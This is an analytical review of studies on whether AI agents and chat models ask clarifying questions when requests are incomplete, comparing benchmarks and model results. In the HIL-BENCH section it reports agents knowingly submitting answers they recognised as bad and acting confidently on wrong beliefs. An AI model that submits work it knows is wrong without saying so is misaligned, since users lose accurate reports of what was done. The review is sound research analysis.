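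The effect of an invitation to ask therefore varies by model. It led the two Claude Sonnet models to ask mostly where questions were needed, but it led Llama to ask everywhere. It can also have no effect, or make a model ask less. The Sonnet results support the view that a model can know when to ask and still stay silent by default, while Llama's results are what one would expect from a model that can't tell when a question is needed.

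### What the wording means in practice

Vijayvargiya and colleagues highlight Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which told complete tasks from incomplete ones with 89% and 84% accuracy. Each figure is the model's best result across three prompt wordings, and the best wording differs between the models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89% with the strong wording and 74% with the moderate one, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 76% and 84%. Someone who chose the moderate wording for the older model and kept it after upgrading would therefore lose 15 percentage points of accuracy in judging when to ask.

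The wording could also make a large difference to the finished work. Compulsory questions raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's resolve rate on shortened tasks by at most 17 percentage points. If optional questions help just as much, the expected gain is roughly:

Gain ≈ ask rate on shortened tasks × gain from compulsory questions

The estimated gain is about 3 points with the neutral wording (0.19 × 17) and about 15 with the moderate wording (0.91 × 17). For Claude Haiku 3.5, which gained at most 11 points from compulsory questions, the neutral wording would add about 0.3 points and the strong wording about 4. These estimates don't account for the possibility that agents ask on tasks where answers help unusually much or little.

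The share of an agent's interruptions that are unnecessary depends on how many requests are incomplete. Roughly half were incomplete in this experiment, but many users may write complete requests most of the time, and even a fairly low rate of unneeded questions can annoy them. If 100 of 1,000 requests were incomplete, then at the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate wording would ask about 91 of the incomplete requests and 216 of the complete ones, so 70% of its interruptions would be unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong wording would ask about 82 and 27, so a quarter would be unnecessary.

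### What counts as a missed question

The missed-question rates probably overstate how often some agents fail to ask, because the experiment counts only questions asked within the first three turns. Vijayvargiya and colleagues justify this limit by saying that models rarely recover if they don't engage early. But an agent that reads the code first and asks on its fifth turn counts as silent, even if the reading helped it ask a better question. The third experiment found that the Claude Sonnet models tend to explore before they ask, so the limit could affect them more than models that ask immediately.

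The experiment also assumes that the agent should ask about every shortened task, but some can be solved without an answer. Claude Sonnet 4 solved at least 24% of the shortened tasks in the Hidden setting, and under the strong wording it stayed silent on only 18%. That remaining silence might be largely justified if it was mostly on tasks the model could solve alone, but the published rates don't show whether it was. In *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues used trial runs to identify tasks that agents could solve without asking.

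Neither reason is enough to explain Qwen 3 Coder's missed-question rate of 100%. Even with answers, it left many of the shortened tasks unsolved, and in the first experiment it usually kept working on the code instead of asking later.

### Number and quality of questions

The third experiment required agents to ask questions and examined what they asked. Llama 3.1 70B asked the fewest questions, with an average of 2.61, followed by Claude Haiku 3.5 (3.49), Claude Sonnet 3.5 (3.80), Claude Sonnet 4 (4.03) and Deepseek-v2 (4.57). Qwen 3 Coder asked the most (6.02).

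To estimate how much an agent learned, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They compared the embedding of the summary with that of everything the agent knew after asking:

Information gain = 1 − cosine similarity (knowledge before, knowledge after)

If the answers add nothing, the two embeddings are the same and the score is 0. The more the answers change the overall meaning, the higher the score. As a second measure, GPT-4o graded how specific and new the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

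Llama had the lowest information gain, 0.101, and the lowest grade, 3.58. The other models all received grades of around 4. Qwen 3 Coder had the highest information gain, 0.179, but Claude Sonnet 4 came close, at 0.171, while asking a third fewer questions.

The models asked different questions about one shortened report, which said that InheritDocstrings, a piece of code that copies documentation from one class to another, failed for properties, a special kind of method. Llama asked about known workarounds, but the simulated user had no information about any. Deepseek-v2 asked what the code was for, how it currently worked and whether any tests demonstrated the fault. The user could explain the code, which the agent could also have read, but knew nothing about tests. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where the code was and what exactly went wrong. The user gave it the file path and explained that properties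 that a programmer redefines without documentation do not inherit any.

Haiku's questions worked well here, but it asked much the same three questions whatever the task. The Claude Sonnet models adapted their questions to the task. They usually looked through the code first, although the prompt listed questions as the first step, and then asked about what they could not find there. Their questions were mostly about how the software should behave and how it failed, which a person reporting a bug is likely to know. Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, and some of their questions were about details they could have found in the code.

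Exploring first therefore saves the user effort, but it may also cause an agent to ask less when asking is optional, since the agent may already have found a plausible interpretation in the code and started work on it. The experiments don't test this because they don't compare early and late questions from the same model.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information by asking questions (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet solved 39.6% of tasks and Haiku 26.8%. This difference seems to come more from their coding than from their questions, because Haiku is a weaker programmer and each model solved about 80% as many tasks as it did with the full report.

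The information measure is fairly crude because it gives details that decide whether the code passes the tests the same weight as details that have no effect. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also measured how close the agent's knowledge came to the full report, and that score hardly varied between models. They set it aside because full reports contain links, formatting and chatty remarks that an agent does not need, so agents that ask only for what matters score lower. Their objection is reasonable, but the ranking of the models therefore depends on the choice of measure.

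A better approach is to measure how different kinds of missing information affect whether the agent completes the task. *Asking What Matters* (2026) does this for software tasks, using a single round of clarification, and also considers which questions a user can answer.

### Shortened reports compared with real vague ones

The ask rates in *Ambig-SWE* may not carry over to the vague reports that people actually write. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with reports that annotators had marked as underspecified in the original SWE-bench. The real reports contained more code snippets, error messages, file references, steps for reproducing the bug, links and unfinished thoughts.

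In one example, a user of Django, a framework for building websites, complained that a command printed messages to the wrong place. The user named the command, the setting and two functions involved, and linked to an earlier discussion. An agent could start work at once and might not notice that anything was missing from the report. Other real reports give as little detail as the summaries. One contains only a request for plain-text printing of a type of mathematical function.

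The summaries are also much shorter and more abstract than the complete reports, which gives agents an easy clue. An agent could score high on separation by asking whenever a report was short, without working out what was missing. The scores of the two Claude Sonnet models could therefore overstate how well they would recognise a gap in a long, detailed report. Llama's result is worse in this light, because it failed to tell the two kinds of report apart even with the clue.

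The simulated user is another source of doubt because, unlike many people who report bugs, it always replies, keeps to the point and knows which files need changing. The limit of three exchanges only partly offsets this. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, played the user and graded the answers, so its tendencies could affect the results at each stage. This matters most for the first and third experiments, which depend on the user's replies.

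## The view that models can ask but have learned not to

The two Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* could tell incomplete reports from complete ones, but they almost never asked clarifying questions unless invited to. One explanation is that training taught them not to ask even when they recognise that a report is incomplete.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, make this argument about chat models. In their account, an assistant has to recognise that a request is ambiguous and then ask a question or say that it needs more information. Training rewards replies that human raters find helpful. Where admitting ambiguity earns less reward than a direct answer, models learn not to mention the ambiguity they recognise.

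Nicholas Edwards and Sebastian Schuster argue in *Ask or Assume* (March 2026, revised June 2026) that developers have optimised coding agents mainly to work on their own, although current models can recognise when to ask.

If this view is right, developers could get more questions by changing what training rewards, without first teaching models to spot gaps.

### Judging a question and answering it

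Su and Cardie took 1,000 questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, from AmbigQA, a collection of search queries that annotators had sorted into those two groups. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses. The annotators had also rewritten each ambiguous question as several specific ones, 2,460 in all.

Su and Cardie tested ten models in two ways, both with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. In one test, the models answered the question. In the other, they judged whether it was ambiguous, explained why and listed any possible interpretations. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then checked each answer for clarifying questions. Most of the ten models date from 2023 and 2024, though GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini came out in April 2025.

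The table shows the results without passages. The difference column is calculated in the same way as separation, but from the model's judgements instead of its questions.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Difference (points) | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
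| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 4.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 11.1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 19.8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

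Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. Every model must therefore have answered many questions that it would have called ambiguous if asked. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

The ask rates are not exact, because GPT-5 nano's labels contradict each other. In GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, GPT-5 nano found an answer in 99.5%, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none, but it labelled only 91.7% as containing just an answer, so at least 7.5% of the replies must have a wrong label. Even if all the mislabelled replies contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked about fewer than 8% of the ambiguous questions, so the gap between judging and asking is real.

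### How much the models recognise

The models also called many of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o, which recognised the most ambiguous questions, called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous too. Its apparent knowledge therefore partly reflects a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they are. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Qwen models, the difference between how often they called ambiguous and clear questions ambiguous is small enough that chance could explain it. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and called almost every question clear.

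Su and Cardie acknowledge that many of the models judge too many questions ambiguous, but this weakens their argument more than they allow. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for about 76% of the ambiguous questions and 52% of the clear ones, a separation of 0.24. By comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a separation of 0.79 on shortened bug reports under the strongest invitation to ask.

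The labels may be part of the problem. AmbigQA counts a question as clear if it has only one interpretation given the retrieved passages, so a model that hasn't seen them can reasonably suspect a second meaning that they would rule out. When the models were given the passages, the difference between ambiguous and clear questions grew for nine of the ten, and the average difference across all ten rose from 12 to 21 points.

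But the labels can't explain all of the bias. The annotators wrote specific versions of the ambiguous questions so that each version had only one meaning, yet GPT-4.1 called 52% of these versions ambiguous and GPT-4o called 65% ambiguous.

The passages also provide some of the best evidence for Su and Cardie's view. With them, most models got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ask rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. They also conclude that passages do little to help models recognize ambiguity, because the models did not label more ambiguous questions correctly. That conclusion overlooks that most of the improvement came from models labeling fewer clear questions as ambiguous.

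### What the two prompts encourage

Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous invites it to look for ambiguity. Su and Cardie's judgement prompt describes the model as an expert on ambiguity, lists four ways a question can be ambiguous and requests a verdict. A model that recognises a second meaning after this prompt may never have considered one while answering. The two tests therefore show that the model can find ambiguity when asked to, but not that it had noticed any and answered without mentioning it.

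The answering test may also have discouraged questions. Su and Cardie say they asked the model to answer directly, and they scored its replies against short reference answers, but they don't print the prompt. If they asked for a brief answer, a model that gave one without asking a question was following instructions.

An appendix table adds to the doubt. It gives accuracy under a setting named "refuse_if_ambiguous", which the paper does not explain. For the eight models with results both with and without this setting, accuracy on ambiguous questions changed by at most 5 points. If the setting told models to refuse ambiguous questions, they mostly did not, since refusals would have lowered their accuracy sharply. That would count against the idea that a model only needs permission to show that it recognises ambiguity.

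A model can also show that it has recognised ambiguity without asking a question. A reply that names the actress in each version of *Annie* gives the user the answer whichever version they meant, but Su and Cardie's scheme counts it as a plain answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes such replies as a recognised alternative to asking, which saves a round of conversation but tends to be long-winded. The share of replies that gave no sign of the ambiguity could therefore be well below the share that contained no question.

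*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compares people with language models, found that people do not commonly ask about ambiguous wording either. Much of the ambiguity seemed to be deliberate, to keep the conversation efficient. People more often asked about the task, and they tended to act first and then check whether they had done the right thing. A model that answers an ambiguous trivia question may have learned the same habit from human conversation, without any training that penalized questions.

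GPT-4.1's results on another test suggest that the kind of request matters a great deal. It asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous trivia questions, but it must have done so in at least 35% of its replies to the requests for advice in *HumanAgencyBench*. Missing information is easier to notice in those requests, and a trivia question usually has a most likely meaning that the model can answer.

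The trivia results may also not carry over to agents because requests can be unclear in different ways. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, whose wording has competing meanings, from underspecified ones, which state the problem clearly but omit a fact needed to solve it. A model that is good at finding second meanings could still overlook a missing fact, because nothing in the wording points to it.

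A better test would look for signs that agents recognise incomplete queries during ordinary work, with no judgement prompt. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested three research agents this way, one of which used GPT-5.4. The system prompt did not suggest that queries might be incomplete, and a classifier checked each agent's reasoning and final answer for signs of this awareness. For all three agents, the most common result was no sign.

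When the agents recognised a gap, they usually stated an assumption and continued without asking, and they recognised these gaps without a judgement prompt. Answer quality fell more in these runs than in the unaware runs for three of the four kinds of underspecification, possibly because agents notice the more serious gaps. The unaware runs, which were more common, fit the learned-default view less well, although a model could recognise a gap without writing about it.

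### Splitting detection from coding

In Edwards and Schuster's two-agent scaffold, an intent agent follows the work and looks for missing information, while a main agent explores and edits the code. In the single-agent version, the coding agent does both jobs.

The first two columns below come from the revised study, as summarised in Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide for users of coding agents. The last column shows the share of the gap closed, using the formula from the discussion of *Ambig-SWE*.

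| Set-up with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks resolved | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete report, no questions possible | 54.8% | 0% |
| Incomplete report, single agent | 61.2% | 41% |
| Incomplete report, two agents | 69.4% | 94% |
| Full report | 70.4% | 100% |

The figure for the full report was 70.8% in the first version of *Ask or Assume*, so the revision hardly changed the comparison. The revision also added Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, which resolved 61.6% of tasks as a single agent and 69.4% with the split.

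The argument from these results to a learned default has four steps:

1. Both versions use the same model on the same tasks, so the coding agent and the intent agent have the same underlying abilities.
2. If the model could not detect missing information, a second copy would miss the same gaps and the split would not help.
3. The split did help, so the model has an ability that it does not fully use while it is coding.
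4. The intent agent has no code to finish. A habit of pressing on towards a finished task, learned in training, would therefore interfere less with its judgement.

The first three steps are fairly convincing, but the fourth is less so because the result has several other possible explanations. The intent agent has a prompt devoted to missing information, which is a stronger invitation to ask than most coding agents receive. It also gives the system a second look at the problem and extra computation. Any of these could improve the result even if training had never discouraged questions. Using a separate agent could also help because an agent with two jobs may do each of them less well.

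The single agent was not in the default condition either. The "UA" in the name of its set-up, UA-Single, stands for "uncertainty-aware", which suggests that its prompt dealt with asking, and it did ask questions. According to Vaughan, 43.9% of them came in the late stages of the work, while the two-agent system asked 41.8% of its questions early and 43.4% in the middle. The experiment therefore compares two ways of organising an agent that may ask, and does not measure what happens when a previously silent agent is invited to ask.

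The timing fits a habit of continuing until something fails. But a programmer who asks late may have needed to try something to discover what was missing, and *Ambig-SWE* found that the Claude Sonnet models tend to explore before they ask.

The best evidence that the intent agent asks at the right times comes from the tasks on which it stayed silent. Vaughan reports an ask rate of 68.8%, and his percentages convert exactly into counts out of 500 tasks:

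| Tasks | Solved by the two-agent system | Solved by the agent that could not ask |
|---|---|---|
| 344 where the two-agent system asked | 227 (66%) | 153 (44%) |
| 156 where it did not ask | 120 (77%) | 121 (78%) |

All of the agent's gain came from the tasks where it asked questions. On the other tasks, it did about as well as an agent with no access to the user, so it lost little by not asking. An agent that chose at random when to ask would probably not produce this pattern.

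The system could still have produced this result by asking whenever a task looked hard. *Ask or Assume* describes it as saving its questions for the more complex issues, but a complex issue isn't necessarily missing information. All the reports it could ask about were incomplete, so these figures don't show whether it would stay silent when a difficult task came with a complete report. Kimi K2.6 was much less selective. It asked on 87% of tasks, with an average of 8.71 questions each, and reached the same overall resolve rate.

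A second agent may not be necessary. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a single agent that rates how uncertain the request is before it chooses each action, and uses that rating to decide whether to ask. It rates its confidence in the action separately. The paper reports that this method outperformed existing ones on several benchmarks and with several models. The important step seems to be considering the request before committing to an action, which a separate agent also ensures. That makes competition between two jobs a less likely explanation, but the rating step still invites the agent to look for gaps.

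### A retest on newer models

The split worked much less well in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *CONTRA* tested it with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 419 incomplete and 80 complete programming tasks from *ClarifyCodeBench*, which lists the questions each incomplete task calls for. In the ordinary set-up, one model chose at each turn between asking a question and writing the code. In the split set-up, an intent agent reviewed that choice and could call for a question instead of code. Both set-ups allowed up to five questions per task.

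| Average over four models | One model | With intent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the needed questions asked | 19.3% | 23.6% |
| Share of questions asked that were needed | 41.6% | 33.0% |

Even with a separate detector, the models missed about three quarters of the needed questions, and a larger share of the questions they did ask were unnecessary. For GPT-5.5, the share of questions that were needed fell from 59.3% to 34.3%. The final code hardly improved, with GPT-5.5's success rate on the incomplete tasks going from 62.5% to 63.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56.1% to 55.5%.

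Each of these tasks calls for a single short program, so the intent agent has no long history of work to monitor, and such a history may have revealed the gaps in Edwards and Schuster's experiment. Fang and colleagues also ran the models at low reasoning effort and used the split as a baseline for their own method to beat. Still, if models were good at noticing gaps and mainly a coding habit kept them from asking, an agent that writes no code should have found more than a quarter of the needed questions.

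Their own method suggests that models can think of the right questions but have more difficulty choosing between them. It repeatedly prompts a model to list possible questions, and after about four rounds the list contains most of the needed ones along with many unneeded ones. The method then discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes programs based on two plausible answers and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. About half of the needed questions survive these checks, but they still make up only 22% of the list. Qwen 3 Coder also thought of the right questions when Vijayvargiya and colleagues forced it to ask.

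Fang and colleagues also compared a coder with a reviewer running the same model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Opus 5 to make 40 small changes to Python projects and briefly explained each one. A second copy of the model reviewed each request and change without reading the explanation. Of the 262 decisions the system identified, 116 came only from the reviewer, 89 only from the coder's explanation and 57 from both.

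The coder thus left out many choices that the same model could find in another role, as the learned-default view predicts. But the coder also mentioned many that the reviewer missed, and its instructions to be brief would have made it leave some out anyway.

### Signals inside the models

Some researchers avoid the problem of leading prompts by examining a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a question. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of three small open models, using questions from AmbigQA and SituatedQA. The ambiguous questions in SituatedQA lack context such as a time or place, which is similar to the missing user information that agents have to deal with.

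The classifiers distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 95% accuracy on AmbigQA and 94% to 97% on SituatedQA, before the model began its answer. With equal numbers of each kind, 91% accuracy corresponds to a separation of about 0.81, far above that of the best judgement in Su and Cardie's table. The models are different, but the size of the gap suggests that a model's activations can contain much more information about ambiguity than its verdicts show.

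A classifier can still find a pattern that the model doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers on labelled pairs, and a question that specifies a time or place tends to be longer than one that doesn't, so the classifiers may have relied partly on length or style. The researchers also altered the models' activations, which moved the models from answering directly towards asking or refusing. But they derived the alteration partly from cases where the model had already asked or refused, so it may have strengthened a general reluctance to answer rather than the recognition of ambiguity.

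*AmbiSteer* (2026) combined this kind of alteration with an invitation, using models that answer questions about images. On one set of 300 ambiguous questions, the three models hardly ever asked for clarification by default, and they still did so less than 20% of the time when only their activations were altered. One of them, Qwen3-VL, asked 3% of the time with the alteration alone, 44% with a prompt about ambiguity and 92% with both. The result fits the idea that something other than weak recognition of ambiguity keeps the model from asking, and that an invitation removes that obstacle. These rates cover only ambiguous questions, so they don't show whether the model asks less often when a question is clear.

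### Whether reward explains the silence

Su and Cardie infer the role of reward from the gap between models' ability to recognise ambiguity and how they answer. They did not compare a model before and after training on human ratings, or train models with different rewards. A shortage of clarifying questions in the training data, which Kuhn and colleagues suspected in 2022, would also produce a model that recognises ambiguity and answers anyway, without teaching it to hide anything.

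Reward could also teach a model to stay silent because it is poor at judging which requests are ambiguous. Suppose that one request in ten is ambiguous and that GPT-4.1 asks whenever it would call a request ambiguous. At the rates in Su and Cardie's table, it would ask for clarification on about 76 of every 100 ambiguous requests and 466 of every 900 clear ones, so 86% of its questions would be unnecessary. Raters who dislike needless questions would mark it down for asking, and silence would earn more reward until its judgement improved. Poor judgement would then have caused the learned default, and removing the default alone would make the model ask too often. Prompting alone can't show whether this happened, so experiments that train models to ask matter to the dispute.

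## The view that models lack the judgement of when to ask

An agent that can phrase a question well may still fail to identify when one is needed. It has to detect that information is missing, and then determine that neither a longer search nor a sensible default will make up for it.

Trinh and colleagues make the strongest case for this view, arguing that the leading agents of early 2026 had the skill to do the work and a way to ask questions, but lacked the judgement of when to ask. They also think training can improve this judgement, and trained a smaller model to show it.

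### Blockers that surface during the work

*HIL-BENCH*, a benchmark released in April 2026, has 300 tasks. Half involve changing the code of large software projects, and the other half writing a database query to answer a question. Annotators put three to five blockers into each task, 1,131 in all. In 42% of the blockers, information is missing. For example, one task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop must be. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East". The other 22% are contradictions, as when a request asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

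Annotators rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, such as a missing port number where most people would use 8080. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without the answers and that at least one model could usually solve with them. An agent that doesn't ask will therefore nearly always fail, whereas some of the shortened bug reports in *Ambig-SWE* could be solved without asking.

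The agents had an ask tool. According to the web page for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the system prompt also told them that a knowledgeable person was available, and to ask that person for anything they could not resolve from their surroundings. The agents still had to decide what they could not resolve.

The table shows results for four models. Pass@3 is the share of tasks a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

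| Tasks | Model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, ask tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
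| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

These figures come from the paper's tables and differ slightly from those in its text, though not enough to affect the argument. The best pass@3 with the ask tool is 38% on database tasks and 12% on software in the text, but 39.3% and 9.4% in the table. The average Ask-F1 is 40.5% and 37.4% in the text, but the rows above average 39.1% and 35.0%.

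The models solved most tasks when they had all the information and few when they had to ask for it. Trinh and colleagues call this the judgement gap. The number of questions suggests that it has more than one cause, because recall depends on how often an agent asks as well as on how well it aims:

Recall ≈ questions per task × precision ÷ blockers per task

GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per database task, and those tasks have four blockers on average, so its recall could not have exceeded 25% even if every question had been relevant. Its questions were as well aimed as those of Claude Opus 4.6, which asked more than four times as many. The two GPT models therefore had low recall mainly because they asked so few questions, and reluctance would explain that just as well as poor judgement would.

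Reluctance to ask explains two of the other results much less well, because in both the agent asked many questions but most were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per software task, more than the average of 3.55 blockers, but only 26% of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, of which only 36% were relevant.

The scoring somewhat understates how well the models chose their questions. The ask tool rejects a question on the right topic if it is too broad, and it matches a question that covers several blockers to only one of them. It also rejects questions about real gaps that the annotators didn't list. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54% precision on database tasks under the same rules, so strict scoring alone is unlikely to explain why its precision was only half as high on software tasks.

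### Finding gaps by exploring

Most of the blockers are hard to spot from the request alone. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks and the ask tool, but no way to inspect the database, run queries or look up business rules. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both conflicting statements are often in the text.

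This makes the benchmark a harder test of judgement than *Ambig-SWE*, where a short report was a clue that information was missing. Here the agent has to notice gaps while doing other work, and requiring it to ask questions at the start would come too early to help. Trinh and colleagues tested only one model, on database tasks, so the size of the effect for other models and tasks is unknown.

### Three patterns of failure

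Trinh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and describe a different pattern for each developer's models.

The GPT models act confidently on wrong beliefs. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, GPT-5.4 used a column named economic_resilience even though the business notes stated that it did not exist in the live database. Giving these models the ask tool barely changed how they failed. Trinh and colleagues infer that the models rarely notice a gap in the first place.

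Claude Opus 4.6 notices problems but doesn't resolve them. It explores at length, using up to five times as many tokens as the other models, and sometimes states that it is stuck before submitting an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report that, without an ask tool, it knowingly submitted a bad answer in nine of its 20 "alignment" failures (those where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up), or 45%. With the tool, it did so in eight of 20, or 40%, compared with 29% to 35% for the other three models. The samples are too small to show that Claude differs from the others when it can ask. An agent that knows it is stuck and doesn't ask fits the learned-default view better than the view that it can't recognise a gap.

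Gemini 3.1 Pro asks broad, poorly aimed questions, and the ask tool changed its behavior most. Without the tool, it often kept exploring a database and never ran the decisive query, while with the tool it ran the query but often got it wrong. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the tool changes how models fail more than how often they fail. In the counts behind their percentages, however, Gemini's failures to run the query fell from 28 to 3, and its wrong queries or parameters fell from 19 to 14. If both conditions had the same number of runs, Gemini made fewer errors of both kinds with the tool.

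Trinh and colleagues argue that these patterns are properties of the models, because they appear in both database and software tasks. Their appendix gives this less support, since it reports that the models failed in similar ways to one another on software tasks, and that none stated that a task was infeasible, which Claude had done on database tasks.

### How moderate recall leads to a collapse in results

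An agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task, so missing even a modest share of them has a large effect on pass@3. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates how large. Suppose that an agent finds each blocker independently, with a probability equal to its recall, and always solves the task once it has found them all:

Chance of finding every blocker in one run = recall ^ number of blockers

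Chance of doing so in at least one of three runs = 1 − (1 − chance in one run)³

Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 0.612 on database tasks. If it found each blocker independently at that rate, then with 3.8 blockers per task, the benchmark-wide average, it would find them all in about 15% of runs (0.612^3.8) and in at least one of three runs about 40% of the time. Its actual pass@3 was 39.3%. Database tasks average slightly more, at 3.99 blockers, which lowers the estimate to 37%.

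The next table applies the calculation to all four models, using 3.99 blockers for database tasks and 3.55 for software.

| Model | Database, estimated | Database, actual | Software, estimated | Software, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% | 35% | 8% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 39% | 7% | 9% |

Most of the estimates are close. An agent that finds three blockers in five could therefore fall from 91% to 39% in pass@3. By the same calculation, a recall of 80% would give a pass@3 of about 80% on database tasks. The fall in pass@3 exaggerates how bad the agent's judgement is, and recall and precision are better measures of it.

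GPT-5.4's result on database tasks doesn't fit the assumption of independence. At a recall of 22.7%, it should have solved about 1% of the tasks, but it solved 17.3%. It must have found every blocker in some runs and few or none in many others. We would expect this pattern from an agent that seldom starts asking but asks well once it starts. It could also occur if the gaps are much easier to see in some tasks than in others. GPT-5.3-Codex also did better than its estimate, but only by about as much as lucky guesses could explain, since the benchmark allows models to solve up to 5% of tasks without answers.

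### Missed questions on short programs

Reluctance is a less plausible explanation for why models don't ask in *ClarifyCodeBench*, because its prompt requires them to ask about any ambiguity they find and lets them write code only if they find none. Its incomplete tasks need 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, more than needed, but many of its questions were not about the missing information.

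The models asked about some kinds of gap much more often than others. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning asked about every missing rule for numerical precision and two thirds of the missing units. No model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing rules for comparing items, such as how to break a tie. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only a few examples of each kind. The pattern is still plausible, because a missing unit is easy to see next to a number, while a program can handle ties without its author having thought about them.

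*ClarEval* found a similar difference under a stronger instruction, which told models to ask about unclear requests rather than guess. In their first reply, the models' questions covered 77% to 87% of the user's broad goals but only 54% to 66% of the missing technical requirements. The exact figures are doubtful because the benchmark's tables contradict each other in places, but the overall result supports the distinction between phrasing a question and knowing which one to ask.

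*ClarifyCodeBench* also reports that performance falls sharply when a task has several gaps. As in the blocker calculation, this is mostly because the probabilities multiply. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the right question on 27% of tasks with one gap, so we would expect it to ask both right questions on about 7% of tasks with two (0.27²), and it did so on 8%. The models don't seem to be worse at noticing each gap when there are more of them.

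Some of the missed questions may not have been necessary. In one example, the request describes a stack of 100 cards and a program that carries out at most 100 operations, each adding or removing one card. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has a card to remove, and counted the model's silence as a missed question. But the deleted sentence follows from the remaining numbers, because 100 operations can remove at most 100 cards. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, although the request still said there were 100 cards. If the benchmark has many such cases, it overstates how often models should have asked.

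When Fang and colleagues gave the same prompt to newer models in October 2026, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the needed questions, but 59% of the questions it did ask were needed. GPT-5-mini asked a similar share of the needed questions, 14%, but only 21% of its questions were needed. GPT-5.5 seems to ask too few questions, while GPT-5-mini also chooses them poorly. Grok 4.5 asked 16% of the needed questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%, and 42% and 45% of their questions, respectively, were needed.

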